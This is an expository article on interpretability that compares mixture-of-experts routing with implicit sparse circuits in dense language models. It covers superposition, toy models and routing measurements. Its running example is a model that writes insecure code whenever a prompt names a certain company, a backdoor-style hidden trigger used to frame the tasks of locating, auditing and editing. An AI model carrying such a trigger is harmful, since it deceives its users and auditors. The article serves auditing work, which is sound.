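# Mixture-of-experts routing and sparse circuits in dense models: which is easier to locate, audit and edit?

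## How a model can use only part of itself

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It stores what it learned in training as numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits part of each layer into many parallel networks called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and the model skips the rest.

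Developers adopted the MoE design to save computation, but it may also help people trace where a behaviour comes from, because the router's choices show which parts of the model ran for each token without extra analysis. A dense model produces no such list, though only a small group of its parts may matter for a given input. Such a group is an implicit sparse circuit, implicit because no router selects it. Anyone who has to vouch for what a model will do has reason to care which design is easier to search, check and change.

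### One token through a transformer block

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for "is". Each block then computes something and adds the result to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, block $l$ does this:

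$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

The term $\Delta r_{\text{attn}}$ comes from attention. The model compares the token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to mix the information it copies from them. In the example, attention might bring information from "capital" and "France" to the position of "is". No other step in the block moves information between positions.

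The term $\Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$ comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. It takes $x$, a normalised copy of the residual stream, and computes

$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}h$$

The three $W$s are matrices of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The entries of $h$ are the neurons. Each neuron has its own column in $W_{\text{down}}$, and the layer's output is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its neuron's value, so a neuron at zero adds nothing.

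After the last block, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highest. Since every layer writes by addition, an analyst can split the final vector into the contributions of single layers and estimate how much each one raised the score of "Paris". The split is approximate because the model applies one more normalisation step before computing the scores. Some recent models complicate it further. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path and that Kimi K3 connects the residuals of different layers with attention scores, so the equation above describes these two models only roughly.

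### Replacing the feed-forward layer with experts

An MoE model keeps the attention step. In place of the one feed-forward layer it has $N$ of them, $E_1$ to $E_N$, each with its own weights. The router $R$ is usually a single matrix with one row per expert, and the layer computes

$$s = Rx$$

$$\mathcal{K} = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores } s_i$$

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \exp(s_j)} \ \text{ for } i \in \mathcal{K}, \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

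$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The router selects experts 1 and 3. Their weights are $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) \approx 0.73$ and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_3(x)$. All of the saved computation comes from not running experts 2 and 4.

This formula for the weights follows Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, but individual models depart from it. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3's router passes each score through a sigmoid and adds a correction bias specific to each expert before picking the top 16. It then computes the weights without the bias. Li lists router biases among the tools for load balancing, which spreads tokens across the experts. If K3's bias does that job, the router can send a token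 to an expert partly because training had to keep that expert in use, which makes a routing record less reliable evidence of the token's content than it appears.

Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train without some balancing of tokens across experts. An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, so the router can keep choosing the experts it chose most often early in training, while the rest stay undertrained. Researchers call this failure routing collapse.

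Dense and MoE layers both output a weighted sum whose coefficients depend on the input. A dense layer sums over neurons, with coefficients $h_j$, and an MoE layer sums over experts, with coefficients $g_i$. In both sums, many coefficients can be zero or close to it. The router sets its coefficients before any expert runs, whereas a neuron in a dense layer has to be computed before we can tell that it is zero. Each expert is also a network with thousands of neurons, while a neuron is a single number.

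### A worked case: OLMoE-1B-7B

*OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts in each MoE layer, 8 of which run for each token. The Allen Institute for AI published the model with its data and code, and interpretability researchers use it often. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total, here 8/64 = 0.125. A smaller ratio means sparser routing.

The model stores 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion on any one token. That is 19 percent, more than the 12.5 percent that the routing ratio would suggest, because attention and the vocabulary matrices run every time. Li's approximation separates the two parts:

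$$P_{\text{active}} \approx P_{\text{always on}} + \frac{k}{N}\,P_{\text{routed}}$$

Solving with OLMoE's totals gives about 6.4 billion parameters in the experts and 0.5 billion elsewhere. The model has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so each expert holds roughly 6 million parameters.

How many ways can a layer be configured for a token? The number of sets of 8 that one can draw from 64 is

$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

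or about 4.4 billion per layer. Over 16 layers the possible paths number around $10^{154}$. This is a ceiling, and the router may never choose most of these sets. But it does mean that 1,024 experts, a number somebody could examine one by one, can combine in far more ways than anybody could list.

### Which models are built this way

On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the highest-scoring American one was Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) bases both rankings on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of capability tests.

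Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are both MoE models. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the table below uses K3's expert counts. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active. Its expert counts come from *Ergo*, a page in the software directory TrustList. The table also includes older models to show how much the design has changed. The numbers for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 come from Li, and those for Mixtral come from *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025).

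| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Run per token | Routing sparsity | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 0.063 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| Amazon Ergo | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 0.021 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
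| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 896 | 16 | 0.018 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion |

The table leaves out shared experts, which run on every token without routing. Kimi K3 has two per layer, Ergo has one, and the Qwen3 model has none. Developers add them so that the routed experts don't each have to learn the same common skills.

Dense models still exist at smaller sizes. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Qwen3 both as a dense 32B model and as 30B-A3B, where the number after the "A" is the active parameter count. Pairs like this are useful for comparing dense and mixture-of-experts designs.

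Outsiders can establish much less about the leading proprietary models. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that their American developers keep the weights private. Without the weights, nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can count the experts in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, or confirm that there are any. Independent researchers therefore study the internals of open-weight models and of small models they train themselves.

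### Features that share space

Routing shows which experts ran, but not what happens inside them. Neurons rarely correspond to concepts, either within an expert or within the single large feed-forward layer that a dense model uses in place of experts.

Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French", and they usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activation vectors. The term is loosely defined, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. If every feature had its own neuron, the neurons would be monosemantic, meaning each would respond to one concept, and we could read a model just by labelling its neurons. The paper shows that a network can instead store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping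 directions, which is called superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a small network that compresses five feature values into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are active all the time, the trained network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero on most inputs, the network represents more than two features, with some interference between them.

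Rarity matters because features interfere with each other when they occur together. If the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle and only feature 1 is active, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels the two small false readings, the ReLU removes the negative ones, and only feature 1 is left, at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are active together, both of their readings drop to 0.19 because they point in nearly opposite directions, while feature 2, which lies between them, rises to 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, so the network misses both active features and falsely detects an inactive one. If two features almost never occur together, such errors add little to the training loss, so training leaves them in place.

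Superposition also produces **polysemantic neurons**, which respond to several unrelated things. Suppose feature 1 is French text, feature 2 is dates and feature 5 is closing brackets. The first coordinate of $h$ is positive for all three. If a neuron behaved like this coordinate, a researcher who switched it off to suppress French would also damage the handling of dates and brackets. Switching off or freezing a part of a model to see what changes is called ablation, and superposition is the main reason its results can be hard to interpret.

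**A sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a separately trained network used to separate overlapping features. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of feature directions from a list that is usually much longer than the vector, and its training penalises using many of them at once. On the circle, an SAE with five outputs should represent the point at 72 degrees as feature 2 alone. The circle also shows how an SAE can go wrong. Features 1 and 3 add up to a point in the direction of feature 2, at 0.62 of its length, and the SAE can mistake this sum for feature 2 because the penalty favours using one feature over two. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes such an exact coincidence unlikely, but the penalty still favours using fewer features. A more practical objection, raised by Herbst and colleagues, is that training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of data and computing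 power.

**A circuit** is a small set of parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. About the smallest that does anything computes an absolute value with two neurons:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

For an input of −3, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 3; for +3, the outputs are swapped. So for any nonzero input, only one of the two neurons is active, and the input determines which one without a router. An implicit sparse circuit in a dense model works the same way on a larger scale. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network can also run absolute-value circuits in superposition, which are harder to analyze because the circuits share neurons.

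### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on both designs use the word "sparse" freely, and it can refer to experts, to neurons or to weights.

An MoE model is sparse in the sense that only a few of its experts run for each token. Kimi K3 runs 16 of the 896 routed experts in a layer, or under 2 percent of them.

A layer can also be sparse because few of its neurons fire. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is zero or negligible on a given token, so a larger number means more sparsity, unlike with routing sparsity. ReLU produces exact zeros, but Swish turns an input of −3 into about −0.14, so researchers have to decide how small an output must be to count as negligible. This kind of sparsity doesn't require a router, and a dense model can have a lot of it.

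Finally, a network can be sparse in that few of its weights are nonzero. Most of the possible connections are then missing, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Developers have to train for this kind of sparsity or prune the network after training.

A standard MoE model has the first property but lacks the third. According to *GC-MoE K3*, each routed expert in Kimi K3 takes in 3,584 numbers, has 3,072 neurons and puts out 3,584 numbers. Its three matrices contain 33 million weights in total, and the design doesn't set any of them to zero. In one layer, the 16 experts that run on a token have 49,152 neurons in total. Knowing which experts ran narrows the search by a factor of 56, but every neuron in those experts still connects to every input. Finding out whether only a few of those neurons fire requires measurement, as it does in a dense model.

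### Locate, audit and edit

"Easier to interpret" is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into tasks. A model might, for example, write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company.

Locating a behaviour means finding the parts of the model that cause it. The investigator already knows about the company name, and looks for the neurons, experts or connections that make the model respond to it with insecure code. Correlation is not enough, because, as Herbst and colleagues observe, an expert that the router selects may still output a vector close to zero. Ablation gives better evidence. The insecure code should stop when the investigator switches off the suspected parts, and continue when the investigator instead switches off other parts of the same size.

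An *audit* checks a whole model for behaviours that nobody named in advance. The auditor has never heard of the company and doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so a method that locates well may be useless if it needs examples of the behaviour to start from. An audit needs good coverage, meaning that the auditor has looked at most of the model and little could hide in the rest. Coverage depends heavily on whether the auditor has to inspect single experts or combinations of them. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and if the behaviour sits in one of them, an auditor who labels them all will come across it. If it arises only when particular experts run together, the auditor has to search the 4.4 billion possible sets in each layer.

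To *edit* is to change one behaviour and leave the others as they were. Testing an edit means measuring whether the insecure code has gone and what else changed, including how well the model writes code for other users. The second measurement is easy to neglect, because damage can appear on inputs that nobody thought to test. Locating the parts that cause the insecure code does not guarantee a successful edit. Those parts may also be used for other behaviours, and an expert with 33 million weights is large enough to be used for many.

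## Theory and toy models: how many separate computations each design can hold

Mathematics and experiments on small trained networks partly answer how many separate computations fit into one expert, or into the feed-forward layer of a dense model, and how much those computations disturb each other. The answers are more complete for dense networks than for routed ones.

### A small network imitating a larger one

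Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a dense network noisily simulates a larger, much sparser one. In this imagined larger network, every feature has its own neuron, and most neurons are inactive on any given input. The real network approximates it through superposition, which causes interference, and this interference is the noise. On this view, a dense model's implicit sparse circuits are parts of the larger network, so reading them requires reconstructing a network that was never trained.

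"Toy Models of Superposition" gives evidence that a network can compute with more features than it has neurons, as well as store them. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to output the absolute value of each of 100 input features. Separate two-neuron circuits for each feature would take 200 neurons. When features were rarely active, training produced neurons that serve several features. Many of these neurons have one primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with smaller weights. Someone who labels such a neuron from its strongest activations will conclude that it serves only the primary feature.

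The paper applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense layer does as much arithmetic for a neuron whose output is zero as for any other, so it is more efficient to give each neuron several rare jobs. An MoE layer skips most of its neurons, so a rarely used neuron takes little computation and there is less reason to share it. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected MoE models to have less superposition. They also suggested that MoE models had not proven more effective by 2022 because dense models were already getting much of the benefit of extra neurons through superposition. MoE models have since taken the top of the open-weight rankings, so that explanation is largely no longer needed, but the prediction about superposition does not depend on it.

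### Storing features is cheap, computing with them is not

The number of sparse features a layer with $n$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $n$, because a high-dimensional space has room for that many nearly perpendicular directions. These features are useful only once the network computes something new from them.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that has to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no features, of which only a few are on at once. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. To read the AND of features 3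 and 8, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both. Other active features set off some of these neurons by accident, but this has little effect on the average when few features are on.

The paper's abstract gives a required width of about $m^{2/3}$ neurons for $m$ features, ignoring logarithms, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Its theorem for a single layer whose outputs only have to be readable lowers this to about $\sqrt{m}$. The $2/3$ power also applies to deep circuits, with extra layers to correct errors. For a million features, the two widths are about 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

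The logarithmic factors are large, however. When every input feature has its own coordinate, the width grows as $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. In their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. At an error of 0.1, the network would need 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as if each pair had its own neuron. The theorem describes a trend in very large networks and doesn't show a saving at today's sizes.

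Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. Researchers often search for a property by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from the activations. A probe could therefore find "mentions the company and asks for code" in a layer that was never trained to compute it. As Shi and colleagues point out, evidence that a model relies on such a feature has to come from downstream behaviour.

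Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, approached the question from the other side and proved a limit. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, with only the parameters changing from list to list. The same ANDs can stand in $m'!$ different orders, so the parameters must distinguish at least $m'!$ cases. That takes $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is roughly $m' \log m'$. A network with a fixed number of layers of $n$ neurons has on the order of $n^2$ weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits, then

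$$n^2 \gtrsim m' \log m', \qquad \text{so} \qquad m' = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right)$$

A more careful version of the argument allows errors on a fraction of the inputs. Adler and Shavit also built a network whose neuron count is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the minimum.

This limit applies to a design that must be able to learn any list of ANDs, and a particular function can need a smaller network. The all-pairs construction gets about $m^2/2$ outputs from $\sqrt{m}$ neurons without breaking the limit because, as Shi and colleagues explain, it always computes the same fixed set of ANDs, so its parameters never have to specify which ones.

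The result limits how many computations an auditor might have to find. Within this class of tasks, that number grows at most about as fast as the number of weights, which is still billions for a large model, whereas the number of stored features can grow exponentially. The counting argument makes no assumption about architecture, so it also covers MoE models. Their limit depends on the total number of parameters they store, and routing does not raise it.

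### Packing circuits into one network

We can see where the interference comes from by packing circuits into a network by hand. The setup has $T$ small circuits, each with several layers of $d$ neurons, and one large network with the same number of layers and $D$ neurons in each. $D$ is smaller than $Td$, so the circuits cannot all have their own neurons, and at most $z$ circuits are active on any input.

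The embedding assigns every circuit neuron to a small set of neurons in the large network, say six, and all six carry its value. Averaging over the six recovers it. Each large neuron belongs to many such sets, but we can arrange the sets so that no two circuit neurons have more than one large neuron in common. The weight matrix of a layer is then a sum over all the circuits:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t$$

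Here $U_t$ reads circuit $t$'s values from the large network, $w_t$ is the circuit's own $d \times d$ weight matrix, and $E_t$ writes the results back. One matrix contains all $T$ terms, and the network multiplies by the whole matrix on every input, regardless of which circuits the input uses.

Two errors follow. An inactive circuit shares neurons with active ones, so its readout picks up a little of their signal. This is the overlap error. If active signals have size 1, its mean square is about $d/D$ for each active circuit, or $zd/D$ in total. In the next layer the inactive circuit's weights act on that false signal and send the result into neurons that the active circuits use, which costs another factor of $d/D$. This is the propagation error. One inactive circuit contributes very little, but there are nearly $T$ of them and their squares add up:

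$$\text{overlap error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}, \qquad \text{propagation error} \approx \sqrt{T \cdot \frac{zd}{D} \cdot \frac{d}{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

The propagation error first appears in the second layer, so a toy model with one layer misses the largest source of noise.

These are typical errors. To keep the error small for every circuit on every input, $T$ has to shrink by a further factor of about $z \log T$. The condition becomes

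$$\frac{z^2 d^2\, T \log T}{D^2} \ll 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T_{\max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithms. The large network has $D^2$ weights in a layer and a circuit has $d^2$, so apart from the factor $z^2$ the circuits together can have about as many weights as the network that holds them. Adler and Shavit's limit for ANDs has the same form.

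Suppose that $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $z = 2$. With dedicated neurons, the network holds 1,000 circuits. The expression $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ equals 250,000, but the logarithm reduces the limit to about 25,000 circuits, the solution of $T \log T = 250{,}000$. With that many circuits, ignoring constants, the worst errors are as large as the signal. If the typical error must be one tenth of the signal, the limit is about 5,000 circuits. If even the worst error must stay below one tenth, the limit is about 400, so dedicated neurons would be better.

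Constant factors also matter. In one hand-coded network with 1,000 neurons per layer, 557 circuits each rotated a two-dimensional vector five times, using four neurons per layer. Giving each circuit its own neurons would have allowed only 250 circuits. With two circuits active, the average circuit did better than guessing for three of the five rotations, but only the first rotation worked in all 557. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, and the errors compounded.

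The derivation leaves out much of what a language model does, including attention and the residual stream. Its circuits run in parallel and never use each other's results, although a network might hold more circuits if they shared intermediate results. The derivation also requires the circuits' weights to be uncorrelated, and an inactive circuit to output exactly zero even when its input is slightly off zero. A plain rotation fails this last condition because it turns small noise into equally small noise, so each hand-coded circuit needed extra neurons to compute whether it was on. These neurons switch a circuit on or off much as a router does an expert, but the network computes the switch inside the shared weights and leaves no separate record of it.

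A neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit packed into a network with many others can use only a small fraction of the neurons. This supports the search for implicit sparse circuits. Many neurons can still be active, because a network can block noise with neurons that are on as well as with neurons that are off. For example, the pair $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ has a constant output when $x$ is below 0 and when it is above 1. High activity in a dense layer therefore doesn't prove that its circuits are large.

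### Whether training finds such solutions

Training does not necessarily find weights that can be written down by hand. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A naive solution computes 50 outputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Each ignored output has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so this solution averages 0.083. The trained network did better, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

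Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network added a noisy copy of its input to its output. They showed that this amounts to training a plain one-layer network on a different target:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

The matrix $M$ mixes the inputs with each other. Setting $M$ to zero removed the advantage over the naive solution for sparse inputs. Fine-tuning without mixing immediately returned a network already trained with mixing to the naive loss. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. The network had mostly learned to fit the mixing term. Shi and colleagues caution that these are single training runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained network's loss.

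Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and confirmed that, with squared error, the network learned half of the functions and dropped the other half. They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight. One output that is off by 1 and ten outputs that are each off by 0.32 add about the same amount to a squared loss, but in a fourth-power loss the single large error adds ten times as much as the ten small ones combined. Under the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was 28 times higher.

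They also worked out how the network does this. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its code word, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 code words. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network outputs the feature whose code word is active. To test this, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature was the top output. Given the code words, a description with three numbers came within 13 percent of the trained network's loss. Because features share neurons, an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. The network keeps this leakage small by returning only about 81 percent of the correct value.

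The two 2026 papers share an author, Stefan Heimersheim, who also worked on the original experiment. They agree that training can produce computation in superposition, but that whether it does depends on the loss, at least in this task. Language models are trained on neither of these losses but on the negative log-probability of the next token, so the experiments don't show which kind of solution a large model contains.

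The fourth-power network also illustrates the difficulty of editing circuits that share neurons. Each feature's circuit is sparse, using about a ninth of the neurons, and an investigator with the code words could locate it exactly. But each of those neurons also serves roughly ten other features, so switching off one circuit would affect up to half of the other 99 features.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

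Shared weights make it hard to audit a whole model, just as shared neurons make it hard to edit one. Suppose an auditor has found every feature in two successive layers and wants to know which features in the first layer affect which in the second. Multiplying the matrices along the path gives a weight for each pair of features. The model needs some of these weights, but others exist only because the features overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the second kind interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic.

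In the previous section's example of five features on a circle, each feature would ideally connect only to itself, with weight 1. The actual $5 \times 5$ matrix $W^TW$ also has 20 off-diagonal entries, each equal to 0.31 or −0.81, which are interference.

Olah and colleagues consider two general definitions of interference. One compares each weight with its value in an ideal network without compression, and the other measures how much the loss rises when a weight is removed. They also trained two copies of a toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The real weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many real weights were no larger than interference weights, so an auditor who discarded the small ones would lose real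 connections.

Testing each weight separately would take too much computation in a large model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features, which means at least $10^{14}$ pairs. They suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to describing the circuits of a whole model, as opposed to tracing one input at a time. They think safety work can probably ignore these weights, though they are not fully convinced. That assumption would be risky for an auditor, since interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note's results like an early report at a lab meeting.

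### A toy model with a router

Routing should reduce this interference if Elhage and colleagues were right. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding a router to the original toy model. Their inputs had 20 features in decreasing order of importance, each active 10 percent of the time. A dense model compressed each input into six numbers and reconstructed it from them. The MoE model had three experts, each using two numbers, and its router sent each input to one expert.

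To see how features share space, they used a measure from Elhage and colleagues called feature dimensionality. For feature $i$ with direction $W_i$, it is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features in opposite directions score 1/2 each, and five spaced evenly around a circle score 2/5. A feature that the model ignores scores 0.

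In both designs the scores added up to roughly the number of available dimensions, so neither packed features more efficiently. The dense model represented ten features and the MoE model eight. In the dense model's interference matrix $W^TW$, any feature could overlap with any other, whereas features in different experts of the MoE model had zero interference. When the MoE features are grouped by expert, all the nonzero entries in that model's interference matrix fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Some features within the same expert still overlapped.

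A larger comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model stored more than one feature per dimension, while the MoE models stayed closer to one, and the number fell as the expert count rose from 4 to 10 to 20. The paper concludes that routing sparsity governs superposition. But the ratio of active to total experts stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 while the experts became smaller and more numerous, so the experiment is evidence for an effect of expert count or size and provides little evidence about the ratio. The paper uses "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, but even when features do not overlap at all, a neuron can respond to several of them if their directions are not aligned with the neurons.

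The routed models also lacked a sharp transition that dense toy models have. A dense model with two equally important features and one dimension can store one feature and guess the average of the other, or store both in opposite directions, which works unless both are active. If each feature is active with probability $p$ and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1, the squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for the one-feature solution and $p^2/3$ for the shared one. The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, so the better solution switches abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in trained networks and found them encouraging, because a sharp boundary implies a region with no superposition.

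Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced the jump in dense models, but with two or more experts the change was mostly gradual. The experts tended to have less superposition, and one of them usually specialised in the most important feature. Routing therefore lowers superposition, but there may be no threshold beyond which it disappears completely.

Their abstract suggests that routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but their results contradict this at equal total parameters. The dense model had lower reconstruction loss at every sparsity they tested, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. By design, a model that runs a single expert must miss a feature when an input contains two that only different experts can represent. The claim holds up better at equal active parameters. In the paper's smallest models, where each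 expert was as large as the whole dense model, adding experts lowered the average loss. Interpretability then requires more storage but doesn't reduce accuracy, a trade-off that developers of MoE models already accept.

The experiment used 100 trained models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary random initialisation, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without substantial overlap, and 387 represented exactly one. The router chose the expert matching that one feature 67 percent of the time when the feature was active alone, but only 18 percent when other features were also active, compared with about 10 percent for an average input. A routing record from such a model would therefore be weak evidence of any single feature in a realistic mixture.

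Removing all superposition by routing takes an enormous number of experts. The paper describes a construction with one expert for every combination of active features, which requires 190 experts for 20 features with two active at a time, and about 17 trillion for 100 features with ten active.

### What routing keeps out

The comparison is uneven because the toy MoE only stores and reconstructs features, while the theory for dense networks covers computation. The packing formula still suggests how a router would change the propagation error. In a dense network, this error depends on $T$, the total number of stored circuits, because the network runs every circuit's weights. In a routed layer, only circuits in the selected experts can contribute to it.

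The gain in accuracy is smaller than this suggests. In the dense layer with 10,000 neurons and 5,000 circuits, two of them active, the typical error was one tenth of the signal. Dividing its 100 million weights among ten experts gives each expert about 3,160 neurons, and each would hold 500 circuits. The typical error then falls to 0.07 of the signal if the two active circuits are in different experts, but stays at 0.10 if they are in the same one. Each expert has a tenth of the circuits but also a tenth of the weights, so the two effects cancel, and any improvement comes from separating circuits that would be active together. These estimates extend a formula for dense networks to mixture-of-experts layers and assume that the router makes no mistakes.

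The benefit is more definite for locating a behaviour. If two of the ten experts run, the 4,000 circuits in the other eight contribute nothing to that layer's output, so an investigator can rule them out without any measurement. In the dense layer, even circuits that should be inactive add a little noise, so they can't be ruled out as easily. The two selected experts still leave 1,000 circuits to examine, packed as tightly as before.

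Experts are also less separate in a transformer than in the toy model. In Chaudhari and colleagues' model, each expert reconstructs the input directly from its own private space. In a transformer, all experts write to the same residual stream, so features from different experts can overlap there even though the experts share no weights.

Real routers may not separate circuits in a helpful way. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that training favors routers that send dissimilar subjects to the same expert, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons. This sharing, called superposition, would keep interference low but make experts harder to label. However, Herbst and colleagues found in full-size models that a single neuron in an expert is often enough to detect a concept.

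## Measurements inside trained dense models: do sparse circuits exist?

In theory, a dense model can pack many small circuits into shared neurons. To find out whether trained language models do this, researchers have counted how many neurons fire on each token, looked for groups of neurons that work together, and switched neurons off to see which ones a behaviour depends on. Nearly all of this work is on the feed-forward layers and leaves attention unchanged.

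### How many neurons fire

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and counted the neurons with a nonzero output. Before training, about half the neurons had a nonzero output on any input, because random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. After training, the average was 2.7 percent, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 percent.

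In the first layer, 93.5 percent of the neurons fired on less than a tenth of the tokens, but every neuron fired on at least one. Different tokens therefore use different neurons, rather than the same few always firing while the rest are dead. This is what we would expect if the model contained implicit sparse circuits.

Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers were below 1 percent. But widening a layer lowered the percentage while raising the number of neurons that fired, so examining every active neuron takes more work in a wider model.

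Sparse firing is weak evidence of organised computation. The same researchers trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels, which carried no information about the pictures. Even so, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer fired. They suspect that sparsity comes from the training process, and showed that the first training steps lower activations in a simplified network.

All of these counts depend on ReLU's exact zeros. Li and colleagues replaced the image classifier's original smooth activation function with ReLU so that they could count zeros, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Current language models use smooth gated activations such as Swish, which produce almost no zeros, so it is more useful to measure how many neurons the model can do without.

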